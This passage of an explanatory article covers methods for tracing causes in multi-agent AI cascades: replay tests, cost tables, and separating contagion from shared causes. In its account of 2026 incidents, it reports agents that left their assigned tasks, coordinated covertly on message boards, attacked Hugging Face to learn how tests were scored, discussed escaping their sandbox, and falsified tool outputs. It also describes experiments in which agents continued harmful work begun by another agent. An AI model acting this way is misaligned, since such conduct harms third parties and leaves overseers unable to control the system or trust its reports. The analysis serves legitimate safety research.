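It is still sensible to use such a tool to make a shortlist. Cutting 20 suspected inputs to five reduces the number of calls from 315,000 to 90,000, including the control. An investigator who has to clear an input of blame should test it even if it isn't on the shortlist, because a low predicted effect is no evidence that the input did nothing.

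### Halving

If exactly one of the 20 inputs matters, the investigator can find it by removing half of them at a time. If the deletion rate drops when ten are removed, the cause is among those ten. Otherwise it is among the rest. Repeating this with the group that contains the cause leaves one input after at most five tests. With a control and a preliminary test that removes all 20, this takes 105,000 calls instead of 315,000.

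The method fails when either of two warnings is enough to cause the cascade and they fall into different halves. Removing the first half changes nothing, because the second warning is still there, so the investigator concludes that the cause is in the second half. The first warning then stays in place for the rest of the search, so no later removal changes anything either, and the search ends on an arbitrary input. Removing that input alone would reveal the mistake, because the cascade would still happen, so this final check is worth its 15,000 calls.

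The investigator can also search in the other direction, by keeping ten inputs and removing the rest. If the deletion rate stays high, those ten contain a sufficient cause, and continuing to halve them leads to one of the two warnings. The investigator can then remove that warning permanently and search for the other. This search fails when the agents need two inputs together, because neither half is enough by itself. The first search handles that case well. The investigator doesn't know beforehand which case applies, but running both searches still takes fewer replays than testing the 20 inputs one at a time.

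Both searches can miss causes whose effects cancel out. Suppose one note makes agent 1 more likely to recommend a clean-up, and another, a reminder to keep all records, makes it less likely by the same amount. Removing both leaves the rate unchanged, so the investigator rules out both. Because this can happen even in the first test, which removes all 20 inputs, an unchanged rate there doesn't prove that the individual inputs have no effect.

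Mistakes also add up, as they do along a trace. If each of the five comparisons is right 90% of the time, all five will be right only 59% of the time. Halving therefore suits large effects like that of N, which are very unlikely to be missed in a few dozen runs.

### Paying only for what changed

A replay can start from the saved point without generating the earlier messages again. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this to train teams of models in *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*. They save the state just before a message, have the agent write several alternatives, run the team onward from each and compare the final scores. The counts of downstream calls in this section already assume that replays start from the saved point.

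Without caching, a model has to process its whole input at every call, even though it has processed most of that text before. Companies charge much less when their servers can cache the earlier work and reuse it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a million tokens of input to Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 when new and $0.20 when read from the cache. Storing them costs $5 for five minutes or $8 for an hour.

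The reuse ends at the first token that differs. If N was near the top of a long prompt, the server has to process the text after it again the first time N is removed. After that, all 50 removal replays can share the altered opening if they run before the stored copy expires. Their later calls share less because the agents write different messages in each replay.

### The bill

The table shows the cost of the 315,000 calls needed to test 20 inputs one at a time, assuming each call reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000, including any hidden reasoning. It uses Anthropic's rates and those in OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The last column also assumes that 8,000 of each call's input tokens come from the cache and that the server stores the other 2,000 for the next call at the lower of its two storage rates.

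| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $37,800 | $19,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $37,800 | $19,900 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $18,900 | $10,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $9,450 | $5,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $9,450 | $5,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $470 | $260 |

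The replay has to use the agents' original model, so the investigator cannot just pick the cheapest row. Caching saves only about half the cost, even though cached tokens are nearly free, because most of the remaining cost is for the text that the agents write.

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer processing at half price. Anthropic's discount applies to requests sent together in a batch, with the results returned later. The investigator can't submit a whole replay at once, because the agents respond to one another, but can send the first round of all 1,050 replays as one batch, then the second round, and so on, if waiting for each round is acceptable. Tools cost extra. Both companies charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so 20 searches per replay would add $210 in total.

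Without caching or the batch discount, the other tests would cost the following on Claude Opus 5.5, at $0.06 a call and with a control of 50 null replays:

| Test | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 30,000 | $1,800 |
| Shortlist of five, singly | 90,000 | $5,400 |
| Halving, with a test of all 20 | 105,000 | $6,300 |
| Shortlist of five, every combination | 480,000 | $28,800 |
| All pairs of 20 | 2.87 million | $172,000 |
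| All combinations of 20 | 15.7 billion | $944 million |
| One input among 1,000 agents that keep their history | up to 602,300 | up to $36,100 |

A company that has lost important files could afford most of these. With a few weeks of an engineer's time, it could narrow 20 suspected inputs to five and then test all 31 combinations of those five, which would catch warnings that are each enough on their own as well as warnings that only work together. However, a predictor trained on single removals may leave overlapping causes off the shortlist, and the combination tests would then miss them. It is safer to draw up the list partly by hand and to include inputs that contain the same claim, even if the predictor ranks them low.

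## Telling spread between agents from a shared cause

If the advice to clean up old files fades when the investigator removes the note N, then N contributed to the advice, but this doesn't show how the advice reached agent 2. Agent 2 may have picked it up from agent 1 (contagion), or each agent may have drawn the same conclusion from N (a common cause). An operator can counter contagion by restricting what agents read from one another, but this does little if every agent would reach the conclusion on its own.

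Removing N can give the same figures whether the advice spread from agent 1 to agent 2 or both agents reacted to N separately. If agent 2 never read N and repeated whatever agent 1 posted, it would give the advice in 80% of runs with N and 10% without. It would give the advice at the same rates if it never saw agent 1's posts but reacted to N exactly as agent 1 does.

### Removing the note and cutting the link

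To separate the two, the investigator needs another kind of replay, which keeps N but stops agent 2 from reading agent 1's posts. Together with the removal of N, this gives four conditions. For the three-agent example, the table sets agent 2's chances of giving the advice, from the earlier calculation of N's total effect, beside its chances without the link:

| | Agent 2 can read agent 1's posts | Agent 2 cannot read them |
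|---|---|---|
| N present | 0.820 | 0.50 |
| N absent | 0.105 | 0.05 |

Cutting the link while N is present lowers the chance by 0.32, which is the part due to contagion. Removing N when the link is cut lowers it by 0.45, which is the note's direct effect on agent 2. Contagion and the shared note therefore both contribute.

Adding both N and the link raises the chance by 0.77, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. N alone adds 0.45 and the link alone adds 0.055, so the remaining 0.265 appears only when both are present. This extra arises mainly because the link carries advice only if agent 1 posts some, which it rarely does without N. N raises agent 1's chance of posting by 0.70, and a post raises agent 2's chance by 0.55 if agent 2 has not read N, which accounts for 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385. But a post adds only 0.40 if agent 2 has read N. Since agent 1 posts with probability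 0.80 when N is present, this reduces the extra by 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12, to 0.265.

Starting with both N and the link in place and removing each separately counts some of the effect twice. Removing N lowers the chance by 0.715 and cutting the link lowers it by 0.32, a total of 1.035, which is more than the original chance of 0.82. The Shapley values would be 0.58 for N and 0.19 for the link, but the four original figures are more useful to someone deciding what to change.

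The investigator can do the same for the deletion:

| | Link between agents 1 and 2 intact | Link cut |
|---|---|---|
| N present | 0.650 | 0.522 |
| N absent | 0.099 | 0.077 |

Cutting the link would prevent about a fifth of the deletions, while removing N would prevent 85% of them. Agent 2 often follows agent 1, but it also often gives the advice by itself, and agent 3 sometimes deletes the files after a single post.

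The null replays already contain some evidence of contagion. N is present in all of them, so it can't explain why agent 2 gives the advice in some and not in others. Agent 2 gives it in 90% of the null replays where agent 1 posted and in 50% of the rest. In this example, the gap is the true effect of a post, because whether agent 1 posts is random. In a larger group, an earlier message from a fourth agent might have influenced both agents, and the gap would then overstate the effect, a problem that cutting the link avoids.

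Cutting a link between agents raises the same difficulties as removing an input. Replacing agent 1's posts with harmless ones may be better than leaving the board empty, and the cut has to cover unintended channels too. Agent 1's posts may also contain facts as well as advice. If agent 1 had listed the largest files, agent 2 might stay silent without the list because it lacked the information to make a recommendation. A replay that passes on the list but leaves out the advice would test whether the missing list explains the silence.

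In a group of hundreds of agents, the investigator can cut all the links at once and give each agent N by itself. This takes little compute because no agent's output affects another, so the investigator can run just a random sample of agents to estimate how many would have acted on N alone.

### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model have the same training, so they tend to react to a warning in the same way. This shared training is also a common cause, but neither removing N nor cutting the link affects it. It may explain part of the 0.45 in the example, because if N leads one copy to recommend a clean-up, it will probably lead others to do the same.

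A tendency strong enough to produce the advice without N or any contact would produce a high figure in the bottom right cell of the first table. The investigator could not tell from that figure whether the cause was the model, its instructions or the task, and would have to change these one at a time, for instance by running some agents on a different model with the same instructions and tasks. Even models from different companies may share a tendency, because they learned from similar text.

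### Effects that pass through a particular agent

The four cells work well when each agent acts once. If agents take turns responding to each other, cutting the link between them changes what both do for the rest of the run. For this situation, Triantafyllou and colleagues developed agent-specific effects, which measure how much of an action's effect on the outcome passes through a chosen agent's responses.

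Their main example is an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A clinician sees each recommendation and can override it. Suppose the AI recommended treatment C and the patient did badly, but in a replay where it recommends treatment E, the patient does well. E may be the better treatment, or the recommendation of E may have prompted the clinician to override it with something else.

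Two ways to isolate the clinician's part can both mismeasure it. The first is to show the clinician E, let the patient's condition develop as if the AI had recommended C, and freeze the AI's later recommendations. The clinician then responds to recommendations from the original run, although the AI might have made different ones after E. This method also always assigns zero influence to a clinician who ignores the AI and watches only the patient, because the patient's condition never changes in a way they could respond to. The second method solves this problem by letting the patient's condition change as it would after E, but it can credit the clinician with an effect even if they never override anything.

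Triantafyllou and colleagues use three parallel worlds instead:

1. The AI recommends E, and both continue freely. The investigator records what the clinician does.
2. The AI recommends C, as it originally did. The investigator records the AI's later recommendations, which for a past run are already in the log.
3. The AI recommends C and then repeats its recommendations from the second world, while the clinician repeats their actions from the first.

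The effect through the clinician is the chance of a good outcome in the third world minus the chance in the second. The clinician's actions come from a world where the AI was free to respond, so they include the clinician's reactions to those responses. The AI's later changes do not affect the result directly, because the third world uses the AI's original recommendations.

The same method shows how much of agent 1's influence on the deletion passes through agent 2. With N present, the chance of deletion is 0.76 if agent 1 posts and 0.21 if it stays silent, a difference of 0.55. In the third world, agent 3 still reads agent 1's post, but agent 2 behaves as if agent 1 had been silent and posts with probability 0.50. The chance of deletion is

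0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

Agent 2's response therefore accounts for 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16 of the 0.55. The other 0.39 comes from agent 3 reading agent 1's post directly.

Fresh draws are enough here because agent 2 acts only once. In a longer run, the third world combines actions from two different courses of events, and the result depends on how the same random draws would have turned out in each. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume noise monotonicity, which means that the options for each decision have a fixed order and a higher draw never produces a lower option in that order, whatever the agent has read. The rule with low draws is one example. They prove that, under this assumption, the effect can be calculated from ordinary records of the system. They also prove that a model of this kind can reproduce any pattern of behaviour, so such records cannot disprove the assumption.

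The order of the options matters. In a test with six simulated agents moving through a network, some wrong orders of the moves "up", "down" and "straight" caused large errors, while the estimates stayed fairly accurate when the agents' probabilities of random moves were wrong by up to 5 percentage points. Because an agent's possible messages have no natural order, unlike the options in a yes-or-no decision, the method suits broad categories of action better than exact text.

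In the sepsis simulation, the AI chose among eight treatments in each round, and a run succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or left hospital earlier. Triantafyllou and colleagues took failed runs and looked for changes to a single action that would have given at least an 80% chance of success. Even when the simulated clinician's trust in the AI was high (0.6), close to 40% of such changes to the AI's recommendations had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. In those cases, the patient would probably have done well if the clinician had acted as they would have after the change, even if the AI had kept to its original recommendations.

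*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2025) extends the method to the whole effect of an action. It separates the effect that passes through all agents' later actions from the effect that passes through changes in their surroundings. It then uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents, and divides the second among the variables that describe the surroundings. If agent 1 had compressed some files as well as posting advice, this would separate the effect of the change in disk space from the effect of the other agents' reactions. The researchers tested the method in the sepsis simulator and in a small grid world where language models assisted the agents. Agents on a message board have far more possible actions than the agents in those tests, and their surroundings are much harder to describe with a short list of variables.

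### The message boards of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 raised the question of contagion on a much larger scale. The first to become public involved an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research after spending six days at OpenAI.

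In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another through a shared software repository and used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored.

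The second incident took place on DSEWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks under 3,700 names. Fortune (2026) compares the wiki to the board in the Hugging Face incident because agents on both exchanged advice on cheating in tests. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers then kept finding more places where agents gathered.

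#### Evidence for a shared cause

The agents had much in common before any of them read a message. METR estimates that about 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

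Several boards also appeared independently. The agent that started the main one did not know about another that was already about five hours old. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* mentions two further boards in the same repository and at least two places on the open internet. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because the model generalised from training in which it was supposed to work with other agents.

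OpenAI also accidentally ran something like a removal test. Earlier agents had left messages in the same repository, but the company replaced it on 6 July after an outage, which erased them. The new runs began the next evening, and within about 20 hours agents were communicating through the repository again. Evidently, a board could form without the old messages. The new runs still had the model, the difficult tasks and a shared repository, and any or all of these may have caused the board to form. This was not a controlled test, since OpenAI didn't run the same agents with the old messages still in place.

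Something similar happened on the wiki. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, agents began posting on 24 May, a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, and activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. The clean-up did not prevent this much larger wave, though some messages or knowledge of the site may have survived elsewhere.

#### Evidence for contagion

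A shared cause explains the start of the boards better than their growth. According to OpenAI, in a typical case one agent left a note or file, often for its own use, and other agents realised from it that they could communicate. The main board in July started with a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The attack spread even faster. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on it. After one agent reported a way in, participation rose to over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to run unauthorised code but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". A few agents read the board and refused to take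 part.

The agents' stated reasons suggest both spread and a shared cause. METR had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers (an agent could be in more than one category). Wanting to know about the scoring looks like a shared motive, but the agents had discussed the scoring on the board for days, so that motive could have spread between them. METR warns that it did not have time to check the classifications closely.

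METR could sometimes distinguish copying from independent invention by tracing which agents had read what. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first. The next day, an agent looked at a third mailbox seven minutes after its creation, wrote that it would use the convention, and made its own. The first two mailboxes look like similar agents solving the same problem, while the last was fairly clearly copied. But agents may copy without saying so, and an agent that mentions another's idea might have had it anyway.

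The 90% figure is weaker evidence of contagion than it seems, because METR analysed only agents that had used the board. An investigator would also need to know how many comparable agents tried to attack Hugging Face without reading the board. The tens of thousands of other agents running at the same time are a poor comparison, because many had solvable tasks or less time to work.

One agent's message can also be both contagion and a common cause. The report of a way into Hugging Face passed from its author to its readers, which is contagion. But hundreds of agents read it, and they may have later acted alike because of that one post rather than because they saw one another join. To distinguish these two explanations, a replay would keep the report and hide only the later messages about who was taking part.

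#### Which replays would settle it

Each possible reason for joining the attack calls for a different replay, on a simulated copy of Hugging Face:

| Possible reason | What the investigator changes | Expected result if the reason is right |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' messages | Hide the messages, keep the tasks and model | Few agents try to attack |
| The report of a way in | Remove the report and run everything after it again | Most agents stay on their other projects |
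| Impossible tasks | Give the agents solvable tasks, keep the board | Few agents join, even after reading the board |
| The model's training | Use a different model, keep the tasks and board | The other model rarely joins |

More than one of these results could occur, just as both N and the link affected agent 2. The most useful four-cell test would combine the first and third rows by varying whether the task is impossible or solvable and whether the messages are visible or hidden.

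Hiding the messages would also remove the access that other agents had gained. An isolated agent might fail to attack because it did not know how, even if it was just as willing. The investigator should therefore count attempts, and add a replay in which the agent finds the technical information in an ordinary document, without requests or encouragement from other agents.

To learn how individual agents responded, the investigator could restart only a sample of the 1,200 agents, each from just before it first read the board, then show half of them the recorded messages and hide the messages from the other half. This measures the existing board's effect on individual agents. Learning how the board itself would have developed under other conditions requires running all the agents together.

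METR could do none of this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that even its own researchers had no access. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, so it would be easier to replay the roughly 5% of agents that used it, but those agents may have joined for different reasons from the rest. METR also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, most transcripts lacked some activity, and at least 96 contained tool outputs that agents had falsified. A replay that copied these outputs from the log would be based on events that never happened.

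OpenAI tested how often a model compromises computer systems while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model is given the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The set-up that all the agents shared was therefore probably a major cause. But this is weak evidence about contagion, because instructions that make a model more cautious when it works alone might also make it less willing to follow other agents.

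How the agents first found the wiki is a separate question. Wu and colleagues list four possible explanations: an unknown channel between the agents, something in their tasks, independent discovery, and information already on the public web. The model might also have learned of the site in training. An investigator could give isolated copies the same tasks and a saved version of the web without the agents' posts. If several still went to DSEWiki, contact between agents would not be needed to explain how they found it. If none did, the model's training and the tasks would be less likely explanations, and the investigator would look harder for a channel between the agents or a link on the web.

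### Experiments on how agents adopt behaviour

Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents continue harmful behaviour that another agent has begun. Their benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios from areas such as finance, software release and medical communication. A version of the model Qwen-27B with weakened safety training started each task, and its record ended when it was about to take a prohibited action. The researchers inserted this record into a second agent's history and told that second agent only to continue. They counted a result as harmful only if the second agent carried out the action.

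Across four models, agents caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks after receiving the harmful record. The most informative comparison is with agents that received the same harmful request directly, whose rate of harm was 5 to 45 percentage points lower. Some models are therefore more likely to continue harmful work already begun than to follow a direct request for it.

The normal rates are uncertain because each model attempted each normal task only once. A rate of 5% means one case in 20, and 0% is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The record also appeared as the agent's own earlier work, and an agent might be more careful with a message that clearly came from somebody else.

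Wu and colleagues use a model from epidemiology to connect such figures to a cascade. In its simplest form, the average number of new agents that each affected agent brings in is

R₀ = d × q

where d is the number of agents it passes its work to before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that each of them continues the harmful behaviour. If d is 2, a q of 0.40 gives 0.8, and the behaviour tends to die out. A q of 0.95 gives 1.9, and it can spread widely. But Wu and colleagues did not measure d, and warn against reading R₀ off their benchmark. In RogueHandoff-20 the researchers chose who received what, and no agent passed the behaviour on. It therefore shows that agents can be susceptible, but it is not a replay of a cascade and cannot show that the agents in July behaved as they did for this reason.

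In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) let behaviour spread further in a simpler setting. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. They separated the influence of the post from that of other agents by changing one and keeping the other fixed. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with probability 0.82 if it supported gun ownership, and at most 0.23 for each of three other posts.

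The number of contacts mattered too. An agent almost never shared a post if 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but if 20 of 100 had, it shared the post with probability 0.20 to 0.94, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini used these measurements to predict quite well how far posts would spread in the full simulation. This worked partly because their agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers. An agent on a real board also reads arguments, requests and technical findings.

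Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how many peers it takes to convince an agent. They told a small model that some of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked whether it would adopt the claim. As the number of accepting peers increased, the probability of adoption stayed low at first and then rose steeply. For a plausible claim, it reached 50% with about three expert peers or more than nine unreliable ones.

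Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 agents in a network and let the claim spread. Near the tipping point, the same claim under the same conditions sometimes convinced most of the group and sometimes hardly anyone. It reached an average of 67% of agents in networks where an agent's contacts were connected to one another, compared with 43% in random networks. The main results held for a second small model and for claims about commuting times. However, the agents only had to accept or reject a statement, and the researchers chose which agents believed it at the start. They did not replay an existing cascade with one input changed.

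In one experiment, they gradually added agents that always believed the claim until the whole group accepted it, then gradually removed those agents. The group went on believing the claim even when none of them were left. Contagious behaviour can therefore outlast its original cause. If an operator deletes N from a running system after the agents have agreed on a clean-up, the agents may keep recommending it to one another, which would make the note look harmless. This is another reason to start a removal replay before any agent has read N.
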